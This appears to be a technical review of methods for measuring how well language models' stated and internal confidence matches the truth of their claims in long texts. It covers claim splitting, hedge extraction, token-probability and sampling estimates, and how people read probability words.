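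TriQua stores the population as a core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The verifier checks the fact and its qualifiers together but marks which part is wrong. Each part counts as one unit in the score, and repeated parts count only once. For example, in a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies while playing for Corinthians, the program may attach the club to both trophies, but the club counts once, so the sentence has three pieces of information.

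Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With the largest Qwen model they tried, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 9.0. When they counted each fact and its qualifiers as a single claim, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points. But the human scores were also percentages of small facts, which favors methods that count small units.

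Another approach is to train a model to split text into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains a small Llama model with rewards for well-formed claims and for correct verdicts from the verifier. The model rewrites each sentence to make sense out of context before splitting it, and notes relationships such as cause and attribution so that the claims can preserve them.

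### How good are the lists?

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a list of claims by three criteria: entailment, coverage and decontextualization. *Entailment* means that if the text is true, the claims are too. *Coverage* means that the claims include everything checkable in the text and leave out the rest. They ran four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot (6,490 sentences), using GPT-4o for each method. Two of the methods were Claimify and VeriScore. The others were SAFE, which extends FActScore's prompt and decontextualizes in a separate step, and DnD, which splits and decontextualizes in one step.

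| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements left out | Adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

To measure coverage, a language model broke each sentence into small elements and labeled each as checkable or not. It then judged whether the claims covered each element. For a sentence saying that the iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes, a good list of claims includes both numbers and leaves out "iconic". Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

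VeriScore missed almost half of the checkable elements, while SAFE and DnD turned most of the uncheckable ones into claims. However, the test may favor Claimify. It used only sentences where the automatic labels and the human annotators agreed on whether there was anything to check. The annotators' guidelines share several examples with Claimify's selection prompt, and one of the two authors was an annotator and settled most disagreements. The coverage figures therefore partly measure how closely each method follows the authors' idea of a checkable statement.

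For decontextualization, they argue that missing context matters only if it affects the fact-check. Suppose a text says that, on a podcast about electric cars, John Smith supported government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare. They therefore had a language model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The last column of the table shows the share of claims with a satisfactory result when the evidence came from Google.

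The four methods differ by less than three points on this measure. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, whichever method and search engine were used, and this matters more for calibration. Whether these claims count as true depended on how much context the splitter included, though some of the differences may be due to the search or the verifier instead, since each version had its own search.

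### How much does the score depend on the splitter?

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of splitting text into claims. They applied each method to the same 6,000 existing biographies, written by 12 language models, each covering 500 people, and used the same verifier throughout.

| Way of splitting | Claims per biography | FActScore, all models | FActScore, GPT-4 only |
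|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| The same with fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% | 54.9% |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Prompt with examples split as finely as possible | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| PredPatt, a grammar-based program | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

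PredPatt, the outlier, splits sentences by grammatical rules, and a language model then turns the fragments into sentences. About 14% of its claims did not follow from the text. For example, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees. The other six methods give accuracies within 2.3 points of each other on average, but 5 points apart for GPT-4. If an evaluator treats every claim as certain, ECE equals the error rate, so a 5-point difference in accuracy changes ECE by 0.05.

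The splitter can change which model scores higher. With FActScore's usual prompt, the smaller of two Vicuna models scored higher than the larger one, 35.2% to 34.1%. With fewer examples in the prompt, the larger model scored higher, 35.7% to 34.9%.

Wanner and colleagues proposed *DecompScore* to decide which splitter to trust. It is the average number of claims per text that the original sentence supports. The prompt that splits text most finely scored highest, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt scored lowest, at 20.0. They also recommend discarding every claim that the sentence does not support. Doing so raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 combinations of model and method.

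A high count does not always mean a good list. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could get a high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same true claim over and over. Huang instead combines three measures: whether the claims together cover the original, what share of them follow from it, and how little they overlap. For the last, a classifier puts claims in the same cluster if one implies the other, and the score is

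$$-\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in cluster $C$. Four independent claims score 1.39. If two of the four are paraphrases of each other, the score is 1.04. Longer texts naturally score higher, so the number is only useful for comparing different lists from the same text.

Tran and colleagues check that every name, date and number in a sentence appears in at least one claim, and that no claim contains a second proposition. In their own example, they split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into one claim about the crash and one about the website. The list passes both checks but leaves out that the crash caused the outage, which may be the part of the sentence most likely to be wrong.

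### Does finer splitting help fact-checking?

Small claims seem easier to check, but the evidence is mixed. Magomere and colleagues compared FActScore's prompt with VeriScore's, using the same small Llama model to split sentences written by ChatGPT. A sentence counted as supported only if the verifier accepted every claim from it. FActScore's prompt produced 11.1 claims per sentence and VeriScore's 2.9. The coarser split gave more accurate results, with a macro-F1 of 82.8 against 73.7. (Macro-F1 measures accuracy on a scale to 100 and gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight.)

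A likely reason is that each additional claim is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject 9% of entirely true sentences with three claims and 28% of those with eleven. But the two prompts also differ in how they select and decontextualize claims, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

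Across six test settings, FActScore's prompt scored 65.5 and VeriScore's scored 69.8. The model that Magomere and colleagues trained scored 71.8 with about as many claims as VeriScore's prompt. Splitting texts very little did not help. DyDecomp made only 1.7 claims per text and scored about 66, though it used a different verifier.

Liu and colleagues found that checking short statements whole could work better than splitting them. With their largest Qwen model, checking whole statements gave an F1 score of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. The gap between whole statements and TriQua was wider with a smaller Qwen model, at 87.6 against 83.5. These tests supplied the evidence for each statement, so splitting could not help by making searches more precise. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hu, Long and Wang with a similar result for strong verifiers.

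These experiments test whether a verifier can tell if a whole sentence is true. They suggest splitting text only as far as the wording requires, but they don't show that an evaluator should leave it unsplit when measuring calibration, because a sentence such as "Brandt was born in 1921 and probably studied chemistry" states two different levels of confidence.

### Taking the hedge out of the claim

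A factuality score needs only claims and verdicts, but calibration also needs a probability for each claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) applies the usual definition of calibration to a list of claims and gives each claim a confidence score after splitting. To evaluate the confidence stated in the text, an evaluator must instead find each hedge, remove it from the claim and record which claim it belonged to.

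If the hedge stays inside the claim, the verifier must judge "Ada Brandt may have studied chemistry", which is almost always true because records rarely rule it out. Suppose a biographer writes that each of 100 people "may have studied chemistry", and 40 of them did. A verifier might accept 98 of these claims. If the evaluator takes "may" to mean 40%, the biographer looks underconfident by 58 points. If the evaluator treats the claims as plain assertions with a probability of 0.95, the biographer looks well calibrated. Both results would be much the same if only 10 of the people had studied chemistry.

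Existing splitters do not separate hedges in this way. TriQua prompts the model to keep words such as "may" and "can" inside the claim, and to leave out predictions and speculation. Claimify discards a sentence about something that "could revolutionize transplantation". In another, it keeps the statement that some organisms are under threat but removes "may not survive much longer". Removing predictions is sensible when nobody can check them yet. But a model that treats all hedges as speculation will also remove "may have studied chemistry", which is checkable. Without the hedged claims, the text would score like one that never hedges, and ECE would mostly measure its error rate.

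The usual quality checks can penalize correctly separating a claim from its hedge. For example, an entailment test would reject "Ada Brandt studied chemistry" because it does not follow from "Ada Brandt probably studied chemistry". An evaluator of calibration should test the claim and its hedge together, by checking whether the text presents "Ada Brandt studied chemistry" as probable.

Finding hedges with a word list is simple but not enough. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "perhaps", "likely" and "might", but ignores any that follow a negation within three words. Ignoring negated hedges may be adequate for measuring how often a text hedges, but it would be a serious mistake for measuring calibration, because a sentence like "it is not likely that she studied chemistry" states a low probability.

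Some words that look like hedges are part of the claim. In "the operation fails in 30% of cases", the verifier must check the number, which does not show how sure the writer is. Likewise, "approximately" is part of the claim in a statement about an aircraft's range. "Historians believe that she studied chemistry" could be a claim about historians or a hedged claim about Brandt. TriQua's prompt treats attributed statements as claims about the source, so the verifier would check what historians believe.

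A hedge may also cover only part of a sentence. In "she probably studied chemistry and taught in Delft", "probably" may or may not apply to the teaching. Claimify would drop a sentence with this kind of ambiguity if the context did not settle it. Dropping many such sentences would remove hedged claims more often than plain ones.

Liu and Wang avoid the problem by having the model write a list of claims with a numerical confidence for each. The evaluator then has no hedges to extract, but measures only the calibration of the list. In ordinary prose, the same model might express its doubts differently or not at all.

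### Why are "and" and "or" a problem?

Suppose a well-calibrated biographer writes, "I am 80% sure that she was born in 1921 in Ghent." The 80% applies to the year and the place together. If the evaluator splits the sentence and gives 0.8 to each half, the biographer will look underconfident, because each half is more likely to be true than both together. If the halves are independent and equally likely, each has a probability of √0.8, or about 0.89, so the evaluator would find that claims given 80% are true about 89% of the time.

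The halves may not be independent. If the biographer's main worry is that she has found records of the wrong Ada Brandt, both halves will be right or wrong together, and each is true 80% of the time. In general, if a writer gives probability $p$ to a statement with $k$ parts, the average probability $\bar q$ of the parts lies within these limits:

$$p \;\le\; \bar q \;\le\; 1-\frac{1-p}{k}$$

When a claim with probability $p$ is split into parts, the parts' average probability is at least $p$, because no part can be less likely than the whole. The average also has an upper limit, because the whole is false only when at least one part is false, so the parts' probabilities of being false must add up to at least $1-p$. If a claim stated at 80% is split into two parts, their average probability is between 0.80 and 0.90. With five parts it can reach 0.96, so a calibrated writer could seem underconfident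 by 16 points if each part is scored at 80%. The effect is much smaller for plain assertions. If a whole sentence has a probability of 0.95, its two halves average at most 0.975.

Splitting at "or" has the opposite effect. The biographer is also 70% sure that Brandt worked in Leiden or Delft. Splitting this into two claims at 70% each would give a total of 140%, which is impossible if she worked in only one of the cities. For a well-calibrated writer, exactly one of the two claims would be true 70% of the time. On average, only 35% of the claims would be true, so the writer would look overconfident by 35 points. Giving each city 35% would fix the average, but the biographer doesn't say that the cities are equally likely.

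TriQua's prompt tells the model to split at "and" or "or" only if each part is a distinct claim that a checker could verify by itself and the split doesn't change the meaning. A careful model would leave "Leiden or Delft" intact. If the model did split it, an entailment check should catch the mistake, because "she worked in Leiden" does not follow from "she worked in Leiden or Delft". But the check would not catch a mistaken split of "and", because each part follows from the whole. For example, "she was born in 1921" follows from "she was born in 1921 in Ghent", so it passes, with a probability that is too low.

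The simplest solution is to treat everything under one numerical hedge as one claim. If Brandt was born in 1921 but in Bruges, the whole claim is false, which seems harsh, but the writer gave 80% to the year and place together. But if a writer is 80% sure of the year and, separately, 80% sure of the place, combining them into one claim at 80% would make her look overconfident, because both are true only 64% of the time if they are independent.

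Splitting sentences into claims can also distort citation scores. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates answers that cite moments in videos and audio recordings. It splits each sentence into facts and copies all the sentence's citations to every fact. If a sentence contains two facts and two citations, each supporting a different fact, only two of the four fact-citation pairs match. The sentence then gets a citation precision of 50%, although both citations were necessary.

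Conditional statements should also be kept whole. Tran and colleagues' program splits off adverbial clauses, including those that begin with "if". Applied to "if the parish register is right, she was born in Ghent", such a rule could produce the claims that the register is right and that Brandt was born in Ghent, neither of which the sentence asserts.

### How trivial claims hide an important error

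Suppose a biography contains the sentence "The Belgian chemist Ada Brandt left her papers to the city archive in Ghent." A historian visits the archive and finds that the papers are not there. The sentence also implies that Brandt was Belgian, that she was a chemist, that she had papers and that Ghent has a city archive, all of which are true. The table shows the scores for this sentence if every claim, including the false one about the bequest, has a probability of 0.95.

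| Claims from the sentence | True claims | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These claim counts are realistic. In the experiment by Magomere and colleagues, VeriScore's prompt produced about three claims per sentence and FActScore's about eleven. With 20 claims, 19 of them true, ECE would be exactly 0. The sentence contains the same error however it is split, and the historian has wasted a trip in every case.

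Splitting a text finely can also exaggerate an error. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's prompt often produces claims that repeat an earlier claim with an added detail. The sentence about the bequest might become "Brandt left her papers to an archive", "Brandt left her papers to a city archive" and "Brandt left her papers to the city archive in Ghent". If she left them to nobody, all three claims are false, so one error counts three times. Removing near-paraphrases may not help, because each claim adds new information.

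Using the same splitter for every text makes comparisons fairer, and reporting the number of claims per sentence shows readers how finely it splits. Even then, a writer who adds background details to every sentence will have more easy claims than a concise writer who makes the same important errors, and a model trained on such scores could learn to add such details.

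## How does each claim get its probability?

Splitting a text separates each claim from the words that showed how sure the writer was. For example, "She probably studied chemistry" in the passage about Ada Brandt becomes "Ada Brandt studied chemistry" in the list of claims. The evaluator must go back to the passage, find the hedge and turn it into a number. Measuring the model's internal confidence poses a similar problem, because the model's token probabilities are for the words it wrote, not the splitter's paraphrase.

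An evaluator can get a claim's probability in four common ways: read it from the wording, combine the model's token probabilities, count how many of the model's other answers support the claim, or ask the model how likely the claim is. Only reading the wording measures the confidence that the text conveys to its reader. The other three methods estimate the model's internal confidence. Counting support and asking the model would give the same results even if someone deleted every "probably" from the text.

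### Reading the wording

Band and colleagues used the language model Claude 2 to read the confidence stated in biographies. If the text gives a percentage for a claim, Claude 2 copies it. For hedges in words, the prompt lists ten phrases with probabilities from an older study of human readers, and Claude 2 estimates values for other phrases.

The evaluator also has to decide which claims a hedge covers. Computational linguists have long worked on this problem. According to *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017), BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts from 2008, helped researchers build programs that detect hedges and the words they apply to. Liu and Cohan prompt a model to list an answer's hedges, such as "I think" and "I could be mistaken". This works when the answer makes one claim, but when it makes several, the list does not show which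 hedge belongs to which claim.

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives a model one medical finding and one sentence at a time, and asks only for hedges about that finding. Given the invented sentence "There is fluid in the left lung, possibly with pneumonia", the model should return "possibly" for the pneumonia and nothing for the fluid. The model sometimes returned words about a finding's severity or onset, which the researchers removed. They also removed "difficult to assess" in 11 cases because it describes the limits of the image, although a doctor might well take it as a sign of doubt.

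Sample texts from the model that Band and colleagues trained contain several harder cases.

- **Hedges over a whole paragraph.** A biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne says near the end that "the details of his career are unclear to me". This could lower the confidence of every claim about his career, or it could simply explain why the text gives so few details.
- **Nested hedges.** A biography of the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco gives 75% confidence that she was called the "Black Widow" because of her ruthlessness and "alleged involvement in numerous murders". The word "alleged" weakens the claim about murders further, but the text does not say by how much.
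- **Listed alternatives.** A paragraph about a classic book gives a 75% chance that it is *Treasure Island*, 15% that it is *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% that it is *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% that it is another book.

Even with exact numbers, a nested hedge does not determine a single probability. Suppose a writer is 80% sure that Brandt "probably" studied chemistry, and "probably" means 0.75. The probability that she studied chemistry is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × $r$, where $r$ is the probability that she studied it if the writer's "probably" is mistaken. The writer does not give $r$, so the result could be anything from 0.60 to 0.80.

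Of the three books named as alternatives, *Treasure Island* is the right answer. If the evaluator treats each book as a separate claim, two of the claims are false, and the text gets an accuracy of 33% although its writer favored the right book. But the Brier score improves from 0.063 for *Treasure Island* alone to 0.029 for all three claims, so a writer can improve it by adding unlikely alternatives. Scoring only the favorite avoids both effects but ignores the rest of what the writer said. In another of these texts, the writer is "uncertain" whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland. An evaluator could read this as two claims at 50%, as one claim that he was born in one of the two countries, or as no claim at all.

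### What probability does an unhedged claim get?

Evaluators usually give unhedged claims a probability of 1. Band and colleagues do so for every model that they did not train or prompt to express confidence. To support this rule, they had annotators read about 1,000 paragraphs from such a model and estimate how likely its answers were. They report a correlation of 0.993 between these estimates and the fixed value of 1. However, a correlation with a constant is undefined, and the paper elsewhere gives the same figure for the agreement between the annotators and Claude 2. The annotators were also told to read the text literally and ignore what they already knew. The test therefore supports the rule for a literal reader, but doesn't show how strongly people believe plain statements in everyday use.

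*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports how often short answers by two open-weight models were right, grouped by the hedge the model wrote.

| Wording | Qwen, share right | Llama, share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

The probability assigned to an unhedged claim should come from what readers understand by it. If evaluators used the models' accuracy of about 0.6 instead, unhedged claims would be well calibrated by definition, however misleading they were. If readers take unhedged answers as nearly certain, these models were overconfident by about 40 percentage points. Leaving those answers out would also hide the problem, and would discard two thirds of Qwen's answers.

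Giving unhedged claims a probability of 0.95 instead of 1 is also reasonable, because it leaves room for a writer to express more certainty with "definitely". The choice usually has little effect on ECE. If 80% of the claims are unhedged and fewer than 95% of those are true, using 0.95 lowers ECE by 0.04.

Decisions about which claims a hedge covers can matter more. Suppose the passage about Brandt ends with "I could not check all of these details." One evaluator ignores this sentence because it does not mention any particular claim. Another applies it to every claim that has no hedge of its own and lowers the probability of each to 0.8.

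| Claim | True? | Closing sentence ignored | Closing sentence applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1921 | Yes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Born in Ghent | No | 1 | 0.8 |
| Studied chemistry | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worked in Leiden or Delft | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If each probability has its own bin, ECE is 0.39 when the evaluator ignores the closing sentence and 0.29 when the evaluator applies it. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.29 and 0.21. Both readings are defensible, but AUROC is 0.17 either way because the sentence does not help separate the true claims from the false one. If evaluators apply such sentences, an overconfident model could lower its ECE by ending every answer with the same disclaimer. Evaluators should therefore publish their rule for these sentences and check whether a different rule changes the ranking of the models they compare.

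### Token probabilities

Liu, Khalifa and Wang estimate internal confidence from the words of the original text. To find the words behind a claim, the evaluator gives a language model the claim and the full paragraph, and asks for the shortest segment that expresses the claim. The model may rephrase the segment instead of copying it, so a program looks for the sentence in the paragraph that shares the longest string of characters with the model's reply. The confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the matching text:

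$$\text{confidence} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\Bigr)^{1/L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$ when it wrote the text. Suppose the matching text is "was born in 1921 in Ghent", each word is one token, and the model gave 0.3 to "Ghent" and 0.98 to each of the other five words. The geometric mean is 0.80, while multiplying the probabilities gives 0.27. The geometric mean keeps long claims from getting tiny probabilities just for being long, but it also lets high-probability words mask a low-probability one. If the claims about the year and the place both map to this text, both get 0.80, although only the place had a low probability.

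The method is less clear when a claim draws on several parts of a text. In an earlier example, Brandt joined the company's dye laboratory in 1946, "which she probably led from 1950". The claim "Ada Brandt led the company's dye laboratory from 1950" takes the name from an earlier sentence, the laboratory from the main clause and the date from the relative clause. Using only the relative clause leaves out the laboratory. Using the whole sentence adds "1946", which belongs to another claim, and "probably", whose token probability indicates only how likely the model was to write that word. A claim may also appear twice in a text, and the second mention often has a higher probability because the model can copy the first. *DECK* (2026), which classifies language model errors by consistency and confidence, lists how to assign confidence to a claim with several possible spans as an open problem.

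Even with the right span, token probabilities mix different kinds of uncertainty. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish uncertainty about what to mention next, how to phrase it and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. Their method, *claim-conditioned probability*, tries each of the model's likely alternatives for a word and uses an entailment model to check whether the result agrees with the original statement, contradicts it or does neither. The probability for the word is then:

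$$\frac{\text{total probability of alternatives that agree}}{\text{total probability of alternatives that agree or contradict}}$$

The formula counts the written word as agreeing with itself. For example, suppose the model writes "Ghent" after "was born in 1921 in". It might have given 0.3 to "Ghent", 0.1 to the Dutch spelling "Gent", 0.2 to "Bruges" and 0.4 to "a", as in "a small town". The formula ignores "a", which neither confirms nor contradicts Ghent, and gives (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.67, instead of 0.3. To score a claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the results for its words, counting function words such as "in" as 1. These scores separated true claims from false ones better than simpler token scores did for seven models and four languages. They flag claims that score below a threshold, which requires good discrimination but not good calibration.

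Liu, Khalifa and Wang introduced LITCAB, a small added layer that adjusts a model's token probabilities to improve calibration. They measured the calibration of Llama2-7B's token-based confidence without LITCAB and found an ECE of 0.045 on descriptions of varied subjects but 0.169 on biographies. The Brier score for the biographies was 0.269, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim a probability of 0.5.

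### Counting support in repeated texts

An evaluator without access to token probabilities can give the model the same prompt several more times and count how many of the new texts support the claim. The evaluator doesn't have to find the claim's span in the original text, but does have to match claims across texts that differ in wording, order and content. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparing a claim with a whole text is easier than comparing it with a second list of claims. With 25 claims per text and ten extra texts, comparing each original claim with every claim in the new texts takes about 6,250 checks, while comparing it with each whole text takes 250.

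Abbasli and colleagues define the count in two ways. In their formula, a text counts if its list of extracted claims contains the claim, but in their description of the pipeline, a text counts if it entails the claim. A text containing "born on 3 May 1921" entails that Brandt was born in 1921, but its list of claims may not contain that statement in the same form.

The treatment of silence matters even more. Suppose the model writes ten more biographies of Brandt. Four say that she was born in Ghent, one says Bruges and five do not mention her birthplace. Evaluators have used three rules:

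- The share of all texts that support the claim is 4/10, or 0.4.
- The share after removing silent texts is 4/5, or 0.8.
- The share that do not contradict the claim is 9/10, or 0.9.

Counting silence against a claim lowers the confidence of true details that the model often leaves out. If a model includes the correct birthplace in 40% of its biographies and never gives a wrong one, the birthplace gets a confidence of only 0.4. But ignoring silence can inflate the confidence of invented details. If the original text includes an invented prize for Brandt, the other texts may list different prizes or none, so few of them directly contradict the claim.

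Counting silence against claims has worked better. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that for biographies by Llama-3-8B, this rule gave an ECE of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.831, while removing silent texts gave an ECE of 0.374 and an AUROC of 0.642. Bouchard and colleagues tested five newer models on two sets of prompts, using an entailment model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. For every model and prompt set, plain support had a better AUROC than either rule that does not count silence against a claim. Using more than five extra texts made little difference.

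One way to make every response address a claim is to turn the claim into a question and ask it repeatedly, but not every claim makes a good question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model can correctly answer "comedian" or "writer", which looks like disagreement with the claim. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but suggests the answer. The best scores from such questions had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for counting support.

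Repeated texts also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 99 trivia questions and then asked for three more answers to each. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers, and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, agreed with all three additional answers.

### Asking the model afterwards

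The simplest way to handle the matching problem is to show the model the extracted claim and ask about it directly. *Atomic Calibration* tries three versions of this: asking whether the claim is true and using the probability of the token "True", asking the same question with the original passage or prompt as context, and asking for a rating from 0 to 10. The evaluator needs neither the claim's span in the passage nor additional texts, but the resulting probability depends on how the question is asked.

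Meyer and colleagues asked their two models for the probability that each trivia answer was correct. They then reworded that question, and also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. The answers stayed the same, but the confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of answers, depending on the model and the rewording.

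### Which estimates of internal confidence work best?

*Atomic Calibration* compared these methods in 2024 on models that are now old. The table shows its results for Llama-3-8B on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions about 38 topics.

| Method | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUROC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that support the claim | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 |
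| The same without silent texts | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 |
| Probability of "True", claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.143 | 0.698 |
| Probability of "True", with context | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 |

Counting support was clearly best for biographies. On LongFact, the rating had the lowest ECE but was worse at separating true claims from false ones. Larger models were better at rating their own claims. On biographies, the rating's ECE fell from 0.268 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.106 for the 70-billion-parameter one, while the ECE from counting support stayed at 0.100.

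Combining counted support with the rating worked better than either alone, provided the formula took account of disagreement between them. For biographies, an ordinary weighted average had an ECE of 0.109, slightly worse than counting support alone. An adjusted version, which changes the weights according to the difference between the two scores, reached 0.041. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores, $\alpha$ is the usual weight and $\gamma$ is a small constant, the adjusted formula simplifies to:

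$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B - \gamma\,(A-B)^2$$

The adjustment therefore always lowers confidence, and lowers it most when the two scores disagree strongly. Combining two ways of asking the model did not help, probably because they tend to produce the same mistakes.

Results from 2026 do not show clearly which method is best. Bouchard and colleagues found that counting support still separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model for its confidence. But ECE was rarely below 0.1 for any method, so the scores were more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. For example, dropping the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised the accuracy of its biographies from 72% to about 90%.

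Meyer and colleagues found the reverse for short trivia answers. When the model stated its confidence along with its answer, that confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. This is weak evidence about long texts, because agreement was based on only three extra answers and so could take just four values, and neither model made more than nine errors. They also had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each. The AUROC was 0.884, but only five of the claims were false.

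For each claim, Abbasli and colleagues combine the share of supporting texts with a second score. For closed models, the second score comes from the model's own wording on a 14-level scale. For open models, it is the geometric mean of the claim's token probabilities. They choose the weights separately for each model. On trivia questions, the best weight for the share of supporting texts ranged from 0.3 for a Mistral model to 1 for GPT-4o.

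Abbasli and colleagues' results do not support their claim that their method gives a much lower ECE than an uncalibrated baseline for every model. On trivia questions, its ECE was higher than the baseline's for Llama-3.1-8B (0.200 against 0.046) and for the Mistral model (0.123 against 0.044). For GPT-4o, its ECE was much lower (0.006 against 0.090), but its Brier score was worse (0.208 against 0.163), as was its AUROC (0.623 against 0.765).

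The method did worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions and false premises. GPT-4o's ECE there was 0.412, which Abbasli and colleagues attribute to fluent, confident claims that were consistently wrong. The AUROC was 0.370, so someone using these scores to choose between a true claim and a false one would have picked the false one more often than not.

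## What number does a word like "likely" stand for?

After matching a hedge to its claim, the evaluator has to assign the hedge a number. Intelligence analysts faced the same problem in the 1950s. A 1951 US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed fixed meanings for such phrases. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12.

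*Value of Precision* (2017) describes a serious misunderstanding from 1961. US military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

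### How do people read probability words?

Researchers usually give people a word and ask what percentage it stands for. In 1990, Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions. They found broad agreement between populations for most words, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). The exception was "possible", which some people put near 0% and others near 50%. Ulmer and colleagues report a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%.

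People agree more about "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* gives the word's standard range as 60% to 80%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such words. On average, people took "very likely" to mean 84% and "rare" to mean 10%, but answers varied widely both between and within studies. European guidelines for medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect at most 1 patient in 1,000, so a table of everyday meanings can be wrong by a factor of 100 in a specialized text.

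Much of the variation is between people. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person reads a word fairly consistently, but one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Other studies cast doubt on this consistency, because context changes how people read a word.

Ulmer and colleagues describe two effects of context. In experiments by Wallsten and colleagues in 1986, people gave the same expression a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. A reader would therefore probably give a higher number to "Ada Brandt probably had a degree" than to "Ada Brandt probably won a Nobel Prize". The second effect comes from severity. When a doctor says a condition is "possible", people think deafness is more likely than insomnia, even when both are equally common.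 A table with one number per word cannot reproduce these effects.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, summarizes tests of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's official scale for probability words. The numbers readers assigned to the words agreed poorly with the scale, and showing them the scale helped only slightly. Their numbers were too low for words that mean a high probability and too high for words that mean a low one. The scale defines "very likely" as at least 90%. If a report's "very likely" claims are true 95% of the time, the report is well calibrated by that definition, but it is underconfident by 11 percentage points for readers who take "very likely" to mean 84%.

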